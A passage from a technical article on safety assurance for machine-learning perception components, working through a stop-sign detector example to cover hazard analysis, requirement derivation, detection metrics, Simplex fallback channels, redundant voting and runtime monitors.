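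- The system must respond properly to sensor readings outside the valid range.

The network also depends on the quality of its training data, and on that data staying valid as conditions change. The list is this short only because the monitor handles everything else needed for safety. If the network can fail in a way that the monitor cannot stop, part of the safety requirement still applies to the network.

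For the second concern, Skoglund and colleagues corrupted the inputs of a network that other researchers had trained. The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle, then compared the estimates with those from clean data. They tested 62 of the 64 bits in each number this way.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest. The size of the corruption was a poor guide to its effect. When bits were stuck at 0, temperature faults changed the readings the most but the estimates the least. One voltage fault, which fixed a bit at 1, had no significant effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed it. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that bit is already 1 while the scaled voltage is above a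 half. Once the voltage drops lower, the fault makes the reading four times too large.

The team can therefore focus on voltage faults in the lower half of the charge range. However, the data contain only discharge cycles, while overcharging happens during charging, and Skoglund and colleagues left tests of the monitor for later work. The monitor also relies on voltage, so if it shares a sensor with the network, the fault that disturbs the network most could also cause errors in the monitor. This case probably deserves testing first.

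A low integrity level is not a safe reason to leave a model out of the analysis. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe a perception module that decides whether a car is on a motorway where hands-off driving is allowed. If the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, the module could mistake its position and offer hands-off driving, and the driver might accept. The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires further examination of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high and do not measure it, so their example shows only that a QM model can contribute to a hazard, but that is enough reason to keep such models in the analysis.

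### From root cause to hazard

The team next needs to know how a weakness inside the boundary could hurt somebody. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on the chain of cause and effect, with classes of root cause and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. ISO uses this causal model to derive both safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. While the document was still in preparation, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, had proposed that it refer to such a model. Burton's version adapts an older account of computer failures, in which a fault produces an erroneous state and the erroneous state produces a failure. For a missed stop sign, the chain might run as follows:

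1. **Cause:** the training data contain too few partly hidden signs.
2. **Insufficiency:** the model recognises such signs poorly.
3. **Triggering condition:** a branch covers part of a sign on the car's route.
4. **Error:** the model draws no box around the sign.
5. **Failure:** later processing does not compensate, and the car enters the junction without stopping.

Distinguishing causes from triggers matters in practice because the remedy depends on the cause. When fog triggers a failure, the cause may be a shortage of foggy training images, or a camera that cannot resolve the sign in fog. More images help only with the shortage. If the camera is the cause, the operator would have to slow the car down or keep it off the road.

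Where effort should go also depends on how errors lead to failures. Burton points out that later processing can filter out sporadic errors but may struggle with consecutive ones, such as when the model misses a sign all the way to the junction. Missed objects are also often harder to catch than false detections, because a plausibility check can only examine objects the model reports. Burton therefore suggests that developers may accept some sporadic false detections in return for fewer misses.

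Tracing such a chain through a neural network takes a lot of judgement, because engineers cannot read an explanation from the weights and several causes may act together. Burton wants engineers to support their judgement with measured correlations between the inputs, the properties of the model and the failures.

### What each kind of analysis finds in a model

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the most familiar technique. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the causes and consequences. A network's weights have no separate functions to list, so Burton starts from kinds of wrong output. In an example for pedestrian detection, one entry is a missed pedestrian. The underlying insufficiency is poor generalisation, and one cause is an incomplete specification. The remedy during design is a balanced training set, and the remedy in operation is comparison with other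 sensor data. The example has no remedy in operation for incorrect classifications, which shows the team that they must deal with those errors entirely before release. However, FMEA covers only the failures somebody has thought of.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the control of the whole system. Engineers map the controllers, sensors, actuators and people, and ask when each control action would be unsafe because it is missing, unwanted, badly timed or cut short. For braking at a stop sign, they soon have to look beyond the model. Hawkins notes that the database of tracked objects has a finite capacity and must merge or discard some of them. If it discards a stop sign, the car may not stop even though the model detected the sign correctly. The model may also misplace a real sign, so that the car brakes for one that applies to another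 road. STPA is well suited to finding both problems, as well as the risk that a driver accepts hands-off control on the wrong road, but it does not show how well the model performs in fog.

Teams can also begin with failed tests. They collect the images on which the model went wrong, look for what the images have in common, and trace the problem back to the requirements, the data or the model design. This can reveal weaknesses that an engineer working from a list of failure modes would be unlikely to predict. In *DeepCert*, for example, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) added artificial haze to small images of German speed signs. Accuracy fell for most types of sign, but the models could tolerate more haze on some types than on others. One model that was relatively robust to haze did badly when the contrast changed. However, failed tests reveal nothing about conditions missing from the test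 images.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend FMEA, STPA and several other techniques for AI models, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example and a section on analysing test results. Neither Abbaspour and colleagues nor Burton compared the techniques on one model, so their work gives no figures for how many dangerous weaknesses each would find. It seems sensible to use STPA first to establish which wrong outputs matter, then FMEA to trace their likely causes, and then test failures to correct both analyses.

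### Turning a list of concerns into priorities

A team can use published lists of ways ML can undermine safety, rather than relying only on its own ideas. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues compiled an early list at Bosch in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world around the vehicle, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its evaluation.

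In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) list 24 concerns for AI systems in general, from a poorly specified ODD to data that drift after release. A team first drops the concerns that cannot arise at the current stage of development, then those that are irrelevant to the application, and records its reasons. The researchers tried this out by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert of a project that detects dangerous faults in power grids. Bias against groups of people was dropped because the only data were voltages and currents, but sensitivity to noise was kept because grid measurements may be noisy.

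The interview, which took four hours over three sessions, shows that a project can follow the procedure, but it does not show how teams set priorities when time is short. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021) does not answer that question either, because it surveys 140 research papers and no practitioners.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives a method for addressing each concern. A development team selects the relevant concerns and breaks each one into goals. For every goal, the team writes a requirement that evidence can show to be met or not met. The team then measures and corrects the component until it meets every requirement. In the paper's example, the component is a model for a driverless regional train, and it marks which pixels of a camera image show the track.

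For this model, the team sets three goals to address inaccurate labels: use a sound labelling process, measure how accurate the labels are and how much errors matter, and search automatically for suspect labels. To measure the effect of errors, the team trains two copies of the model in the same way, one on accurate labels and the other on deliberately corrupted ones, then tests both on accurately labelled images. If the difference in performance is small, errors of that kind probably need little further effort. The team can repeat the test for other kinds of error. Schnitzer and colleagues expect systematic errors to do more harm than random ones, which networks often tolerate. An annotator would make a systematic error by always marking only the metal rails when the guideline means the whole track.

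For robustness, they excluded deliberate attacks on the model because the train's risk analysis had rated their likelihood as negligible, and because they doubted the benefit of training a model to resist them. They kept sensor noise, poor light, dirt on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes in the image. The exclusion may not be justified for stop signs, since anyone can put a sticker on one.

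The method gives limited help with setting priorities. Schnitzer and colleagues chose three concerns they considered especially critical, without using a scoring scheme. They leave the numerical thresholds to experts on each project. They also accept that dealing with every concern would not give an estimate of the probability of harm. The method classes each concern as either relevant or irrelevant, so it may not shorten a long list.

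The FAA looks at the finished model instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has described six characteristics to industry:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
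| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid range of inputs |

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The six characteristics work better for finding gaps than for ranking problems. For the stop-sign detector, fog would come under sensitivity and rare signs under data completeness. Label errors are not among the six, but they can distort measured precision, which relies on the labels. If annotators missed a half-hidden sign, the model gets a good score for missing it too.

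### Ranking the weaknesses of the stop-sign detector

Suppose the detector is in the driverless city car rated ASIL D, and the car also has a map of permanent stop signs. The team works back from a missed sign to four possible explanations.

Fog can affect every frame as the car approaches the junction, and Hawkins considers it particularly challenging for the vehicle's camera. Partly hidden signs are more common in a city, but the view changes as the car moves, so the component may recognise the sign in a later frame. Rare types of sign are scarce in the training data, as Hawkins found for some wildlife warnings. The equivalent here might be a temporary stop sign at roadworks, which the map would not contain. People label the images largely by hand and may overlook partly hidden signs, which distorts both training and tests.

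A rough calculation helps to compare these. Let *n* be the number of approaches in every 10,000 that meet the trigger, *m* the share of them in which the model misses the sign throughout, and *c* the share of those misses that another part of the car catches, which Burton calls diagnostic coverage. The number of dangerous misses left is then

*n* × *m* × (1 − *c*).

The figures in this table are invented.

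| Rank | Focus area | *n* | *m* | *c* | Misses left | First task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels on partly hidden signs | – | – | – | Unknown | Have a second person relabel a sample |
| 2 | Temporary stop signs | 10 | 40% | 0% | 4 | Collect images at roadworks |
| 3 | Fog | 100 | 20% | 90% | 2 | Measure misses as fog thickens |
| 4 | Partly hidden signs | 400 | 2% | 90% | 0.8 | Test whole approaches as well as single frames |

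Labels rank first, although they have no figure, because they could make the 2% in the last row badly wrong. If the true share were 15%, partly hidden signs would leave six misses and rank above both fog and temporary signs. Temporary signs rank above fog, even though the car meets them a tenth as often, because the map catches none of the misses. In a foggier city with 300 affected approaches, fog would also leave six misses and rank above temporary signs.

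Because the order is so sensitive, the team should first measure the figures that could change it, then recalculate it after each round of tests. All four areas lead to the same hazard, so the team doesn't need to compare severity. If it added false detections to the table, it would also have to weigh how severe the harm would be.

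## Turning a safety requirement into one a model can be tested against

A ranked list of weaknesses shows a team where to look first, but not when the detector is good enough to release. To decide that, the team needs numerical requirements derived from the hazard. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated vehicles while they drive, still calls the step from goal to detailed specification a major open issue. Hawkins attempts this step in the stop-sign case, and we can check how well the attempt succeeds with simple arithmetic.

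### From missed signs to video frames

Hawkins starts from an analysis, in line with ISO 26262, of how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the signs the car should meet over the same distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system architect works out in how many of them the detector must find it for the car to respond safely. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away the sign may be when the detector first finds it. Three safety requirements (SR) follow:

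- **SR1:** the requirement introduced earlier, a correct detection in 95% of frames with a sign within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in no more than 1% of frames.
- **SR3:** the detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 paraphrases Hawkins's requirement that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, the original wording would allow a detector to report a false sign in 98% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the component must be right in at least 99% of frames, but the requirement should be worded so that testers don't have to guess.

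Hawkins gives no figure for the tolerable number of misses, so nobody can check whether 95% follows from it. To illustrate such a check with invented figures, suppose the car meets 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one every 100,000 miles. It meets 50,000 signs over that distance, so the tolerable probability of missing each sign is 1 in 50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

At 30 mph, a car that brakes comfortably, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 45 metres to stop. If the detector can find the sign from 80 metres away, the car has 35 metres in which to decide. It covers that distance in 2.6 seconds, or 78 frames at 30 frames a second. At 40 mph, comfortable braking takes all 80 metres and leaves no time to decide. The distance in SR1 is therefore sufficient only up to a certain speed, and an operator who raises the car's speed limit has to change the requirement too.

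Whether detecting the sign in 95% of frames is enough depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose the car bases its decision on ten frames and overlooks a sign only if the detector misses it in all ten. If the misses were independent, the probability of overlooking a sign would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they were fully correlated, so that the detector found a given sign either in every frame or in none, the probability would be 5%. Both detectors satisfy SR1, but a car with the second would overlook 25 signs per 1,000 miles, which is 2,500 times the tolerable number.

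Real detectors fall somewhere between the two. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In its example from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. To model this, the paper gives each tracked object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to persist from one step to the next.

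The same idea gives a rough estimate for stop signs. Let *r* be the probability that the detector misses a frame if it missed the previous one. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.05 × *r*⁹.

| *r* | Probability of ten misses running | Signs missed per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion | Practically none |
| 0.42 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
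| 0.9 | 1.9% | 10 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 5% | 25 |

The detector stays within the invented tolerance only if *r* is about 0.42 or less, but SR1 does not limit *r*. It could plausibly be near 0.9, because consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and a branch that hides the sign in one will usually hide it in the next.

A better requirement would count approaches to a junction instead of frames. For example, the detector might have to find the sign in at least five of the ten frames on all but 1 in 50,000 approaches. Testing it would take far more driving, but it would measure the event that could hurt somebody.

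Correlation causes the same problem for false detections. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate allows one false detection about every 3.3 seconds. A car that braked for each one would be unusable, so the decision component has to wait for detections in several consecutive frames. Three false detections in a row would occur about once every nine hours if they were independent, but an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause one in every frame until the car has passed it. Waiting for more frames also leaves less time to brake and makes a missed sign more likely. The team therefore has to set SR1, SR2 and the number of confirming frames together.

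### Precision, recall and mean average precision

People who train object detectors usually measure them with a standard set of scores. In the definitions below, a true positive is a correct detection, a false positive is a reported sign that is not there, and a false negative is a missed sign.

- **Precision** is the share of reported signs that are real: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
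- **Recall** is the share of real signs that the detector reports: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** compares the predicted box with the true one. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Testers normally count a detection as correct only if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.
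- **Average precision (AP)** covers all the confidence levels at which the detector could operate. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.
- **Mean average precision (mAP)** is the mean of the AP values for all the types of object.

Hawkins turns the three safety requirements into two machine learning requirements (MLR). MLR1 requires an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 requires the detector to meet MLR1 across all the grades of weather, light, obscuration and damage counted earlier. mAP makes some sense as the metric because it reflects misses through recall, false detections through precision and position through IoU. Hawkins accepts that the team must still justify why 0.90 is high enough to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3. That is difficult because mAP is a composite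 score, so a detector can reach 0.90 and still fail one of the three safety requirements.

A detector could find 92% of stop signs with no false detections, yet never find the other 8% at any confidence level. Its AP would be 0.92, so it would pass MLR1 but fail SR1. AP also summarises performance across all confidence levels, while the car will operate at only one.

Precision is a poor substitute for SR2 because it depends on the proportion of test images that contain a sign. Suppose a detector exactly meets SR1 and SR2. On 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. On a road where one frame in 100 contains a sign, the same 950 correct detections come with 990 false ones, and precision drops to 49%.

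The link between IoU and metres is weaker still. If a camera shows a 75 cm wide sign as 9.4 pixels wide at 80 metres, a predicted box that lies inside the true box but is one pixel smaller in width and height has an IoU of 0.80 and passes easily. A car that judged distance from the size of the box would place the sign nearly 10 metres too far away, about eight times the error that SR3 permits. IoU is stricter than SR3 for sideways errors. A box of the right size that is more than 25 cm off to the side falls below an IoU of 0.5, although SR3 would accept 1.2 metres.

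Hawkins asks the team to show that an IoU violating the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This seems backwards. The team has to show that every position error above 1.2 metres pushes the IoU below the threshold, because otherwise some dangerous errors will pass. MLR1 also needs to state an IoU threshold, since the same detector scores lower at a higher threshold.

Averaging over sign types can also hide failures. If 42 of the 43 types in the data had an AP of 0.92 and stop signs had an AP of 0.10, the mAP over all 43 would still be 0.90. MLR1 avoids this as long as the team calculates the metric for stop signs alone.

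MLR2 similarly leaves open whether the threshold applies to each weather condition separately. Suppose 2% of test frames show dense fog, and the detector finds 40% of signs in those frames and 97% in all others. Its overall recall is 96%, which hides the poor performance in fog unless the team applies the threshold to each condition. Hawkins grades rain and fog as none, low, medium or high, but two testers could easily disagree about what counts as medium fog. Specifying visibility in metres would settle this. For fog, Hawkins also wants the detector to be no worse at spotting stop signs than a competent human driver. This is a different standard from an mAP of 0.90, and to apply it the team would have to measure how well human drivers spot stop signs in fog.

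It would be safer to test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately, at the confidence level the car will use, and to keep mAP for comparing candidate models. Agreeing on the thresholds early also saves work. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), a study of industrial practice, links inconsistent performance thresholds to later recalibration.

### Scores that follow the danger more closely

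Standard scores treat all errors of one kind alike. *EPSM* (2025) criticises F1 (a combination of precision and recall), AP and mAP for ignoring what an object is and how fast it is moving. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector YOLOv3 reached a precision of 0.86 in one test but a safety score of only 0.20. Precision takes no account of missed objects, which helps explain the gap. In a rural scene, the safety score was the more favourable one because the object that the detectors hardly ever found was too far away to matter.

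In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem by comparing two imperfect predictions of a truck's position. Both have the same IoU and the same error in metres, but one places the truck farther away than it is, so the car may brake too late. Their score measures whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and whether it is at least as close to the car as the real object. They average this score with the standard one for nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

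In simulated driving, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the standard nuScenes score and 0.699 for mAP. Squaring these figures shows that mAP accounted for about half of the variation in collisions and the combined score for about 86%. The collision rate of a complete driving model fell by nearly 30% when it was trained with a related measure that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car.

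This is good evidence that the choice of score matters, but the collisions used to validate the combined score were simulated, and the score's inventors ran the comparison. A correlation also does not show what score is high enough. The team working on stop signs would need its own version of the score because the dangerous mistakes are different. For example, a car that places the sign too far ahead could stop in the middle of the junction.

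Some requirements also need a counterpart that the car can measure on the road. As Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, a car cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian, so it has to rely on indirect indicators, such as the model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. They assume that companies have processes for choosing such indicators but know of none that is public.

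### Deriving a model requirement from an aircraft safety objective

Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center derives the model's target directly from the system's safety objective in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. He does this for the warning that the aircraft braking system mentioned earlier gives to pilots taxiing towards a restricted area. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Conventional code then confirms a sign if the network has found it often enough in the latest 12 images.

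The size of this window depends on the aircraft and its crew. The system must work at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and detect signs from at most 85 metres. It must also allow for a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres. The aircraft covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, enough time for 12 images at ten a second.

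The derivation has four steps:

1. **Rate the failure.** The pilots are the main protection and the system is an extra layer, so a malfunction of the warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. **Allocate a share to the ML component.** A fault tree, which traces a failure back to combinations of causes, gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Allowing for an average of two signs per flight halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
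3. **Model the confirmation.** The code needs at least six detections, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images.
4. **Solve for the network's miss rate.** If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The failure probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 to leave some margin, so the model must achieve a recall of at least 0.9 on the test data. With *p* at 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

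The result depends on the approximation used. An earlier assessment of the same system used a different approximation and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with five confirmations. Pai's formula gives that combination a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

The same formula works for the stop-sign detector. With a 5% miss rate and a rule that the detector must find the sign in at least five of ten frames, the probability of failure is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the invented tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Requiring six of ten raises the probability to 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high.

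All of this assumes independence, and Pai concedes that successive images from one camera are not independent. Pai responds that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between perfect detection and consistent failure, so targets derived from it are the minimum that the component must achieve.

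That defence works only if the developers also verify that the whole component's probability of failing to confirm a sign is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. A recall of 0.9 is not enough, because a network that missed one sign in ten throughout the approach would still reach it, yet the system would fail 10% of the time, 500 times the limit. The recall figure is therefore best used as a target during development, with the final test on complete approaches.

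The method does not yet cover false detections or signs that the network confuses with others, and Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic. It also assumes that image processing before the network adds no errors, and it leaves robustness to later work. It still improves on choosing a round number for mAP, because a reviewer can trace 0.9 back to the safety objective and challenge each assumption along the way.

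### Where the tolerable risk comes from

The fault tree gave Pai a failure budget to start from. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already done the corresponding work for a car by breaking the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle down into error rates and other targets for the AI component. They describe the framework that BMW used to develop its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road.

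According to the document, engineers use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break a safety requirement down into one a model can be tested against. Werling and colleagues argue, however, that neither standard shows how to do this at Level 3 and above. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system because it will always miss something. ISO 21448 recommends the breakdown but is vague about the method. The lack of a method matters less when a driver is watching. For example, a lane-keeping system that limits its own steering force might be allowed one failure per 1,000 hours, which road tests can demonstrate.

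The objection seems fair, since ISO's document covers metrics and thresholds but leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. Hawkins's example has the same gap, because it doesn't show the analysis that produced the tolerable number of missed signs.

Werling and colleagues fill the gap by starting from injuries. The system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, at each level of severity and with a safety margin. In their illustration, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers list the hazardous scenarios, give each one a share of the permitted risk, and calculate how often the system may fail in it:

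injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(injury).

For example, suppose that once every 50 hours the car ahead steers around a vehicle partly blocking the lane, that a collision is certain if the system does nothing, and that one collision in ten is fatal. A limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour then allows the system to fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. No single sensor could plausibly achieve that, so the design divides the task among a camera, a radar and a lidar.

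The engineers then test each sensor on a test track and in traffic. They record the distance at which it detects the obstacle, rather than a pass or fail, because a late detection may still reduce the speed of the impact. A statistical model combines these distances with speed, the position of the obstacle and other conditions that could affect several sensors at once. The engineers run the model about 100,000 times to estimate the risk of injury.

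In the worked example, the first result was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. The analysis showed that the car's own speed contributed most to the risk, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could go than traffic in the neighbouring lanes. This brought the risk within budget without a better detector. A team that had started with a fixed mAP target would probably have missed this solution.

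The same calculation can test the tolerance invented for stop signs. Suppose the city car meets ten signs an hour, 5% of missed signs lead to a collision and 10% of collisions cause a severe injury. Missing 1 sign in 50,000 would then cause 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour. If the budget for this hazard were 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car could miss only 1 sign in 5 million, so a tolerance of one miss every 100,000 miles would allow a hundred times too many misses.

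The framework has several limits. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of scenarios, and the calculated risk leaves out any scenario missing from the list. They rely on data from a large fleet of customer cars, which a new manufacturer would not have. BMW's system works in a much simpler setting than a city with stop signs. The published numbers are illustrations, and some are deliberately unrealistic. Werling and colleagues say the system is performing as expected on the road, but they give no figures.

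The simulation does not cover software faults, which engineers still handle with the ISO 26262 methods for each ASIL. The calculated failure rate does not determine the ASIL. The partly blocked lane gets only ASIL B, although the system may fail in no more than one encounter in 2 million. Splitting the task among three sensors does not lower any sensor's ASIL, because none can meet the original requirement alone. Werling and colleagues want a revised standard that ties each ASIL to a failure probability, as IEC 61508 does for its SILs.

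## Surrounding the model with monitors and redundant channels

BMW's engineers divided the task among three sensors because none could meet the requirement alone. When a system needs a high integrity level but its model reaches only a lower one, designers similarly give part of the safety requirement to another element. The gain depends on whether that element still works when the model fails.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three patterns from the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469. If engineers can build a simpler function without AI, it can serve as a back-up, even if all it does is stop the machine. If they can define which outputs are safe, a supervisor can hold the model within those limits. If they can do neither, they need to run several models and take a vote on their outputs. Operators can also restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to keep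 the system away from conditions that the model handles badly.

### Safety envelopes and fallback channels

A safety envelope is a fixed limit on what the system may do, whatever the model's output. For the stop-sign detector, conventional code could cap how hard the car brakes when a detected sign is the only reason to stop, which gives the driver behind more time to react if the detection is false. Engineers can build the cap to a high integrity level because it depends only on braking force, which simple sensors measure. The envelope doesn't protect against a missed sign. Driving on at 30 mph is within any sensible limit, and it is dangerous only because of the sign, which the code's measurements don't show.

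A fallback channel takes over control completely. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simple controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to neural networks. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover, so engineers must work out which states it can recover from.

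Nesti and colleagues calculated the region for a pendulum balanced upright. For a small rover, they instead set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. They ran the networks and the safety functions on one chip, using a hypervisor (software that keeps virtual machines apart) to stop the networks from disturbing the safety functions. They warn that switching back and forth between the two can itself make a machine unstable, and that engineers must account for the delay between them.

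Aviation already has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It requires the run-time assurance components to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. In return, it allows this protection as an alternative to assuring the complex function during design, which leaves the model unverified. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the protection is meant to limit a learned controller's authority.

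All of this assumes that the monitor has a reliable measurement of the machine's state. An angle sensor provides one for a pendulum, but a car's state includes the signs around it, which the model itself has to detect. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that a controller proved safe with perfect perception loses that guarantee when a neural network provides the measurements. The paper also excludes the trivial solution of always braking. A car that stopped at every junction would never run a stop sign, but it would delay its passengers and the traffic behind it.

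An independent checker is hard to build because, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A conventional checker has to settle for an easier task. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses lidar to check only whether an obstacle is there. Its algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

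*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This leads to a speed limit. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, the lidar is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested this check and an improved version in simulation. They made a learned driving system ignore a stationary obstacle in its lane. Without the check, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With the check, the car never hit it, but stopped in the road and didn't finish the route. When they moved the obstacle to the next lane, the original check could still stop the car unnecessarily. The improved version used the learned system's lane estimates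 to determine that the obstacle was not in the way, so the car drove on.

The guarantee holds only when the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it offers little protection when the detector misses a stop sign. Lidar may detect the post, but the check does not establish what the sign means, and the guarantee does not cover traffic moving across the junction. The verified channel therefore does not cover the accident that gave the detector its ASIL D rating.

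### Several sensors or models with a vote

Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of signs, and their misses are independent. A majority vote then misses a sign on about 1 approach in 3,400. Stopping whenever any detector reports a sign reduces this to 1 in a million, but the car then also brakes for every false detection. The team has to consider both missed signs and unnecessary braking when it chooses the voting rule.

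*Connected Dependability Cage* describes a monitor that compares the lists of objects that several different perception models detect in a zone around the car. A majority of the models must confirm each object, and the monitor gives a warning if the lists differ by more than tolerances derived from the hazard analysis. But if all the models miss the same sign, their lists agree and the monitor gives no warning.

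Identical copies of a component do not protect against design faults, because every copy has the same ones. According to *GURU* (2026), the established defence in nuclear plants is to use different designs. But different designs can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating. Most of the versions had failures, and these coincided significantly more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Later work identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important cause. Models trained on the same images could also fail together.

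*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. If γ is the correlation between the voters' errors, *n* voters are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones, measured by how much their combined vote varies. At a correlation of 0.5, three models are worth 1.5. At 0.1, even a thousand are worth only about ten.

Egawa and Mariani list ways to reduce the correlation between errors, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and kinds of AI, but don't say how much each one reduces it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) measures correlated errors but derives no general limits, and it restricts its conclusions to the models and datasets it examined. A different source of information seems the best choice, because a map still shows a sign that fog hides from a camera, although it would miss a temporary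 sign at roadworks.

### Keeping the system out of difficult conditions

Narrowing the ODD can reduce the demands on the model without changing the model itself. The system must then detect when it is leaving the ODD and have a safe way to respond. Position and time of day are easy to check, but measuring glare or the thickness of fog may require another perception system.

Dario and colleagues give an example of the problem in their study of a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. Their ODD requires clear daylight, good weather and an aircraft within a defined approach path. The dataset had no weather records, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. Adding artificial fog to the images did not change those readings, so the monitor could not detect that the aircraft had left its ODD.

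### How runtime monitors work

Runtime monitors differ mainly in what they measure.

- **Input range checks** compare quantities such as position, speed or brightness with fixed limits. Engineers can assure the simplest ones like any other code.
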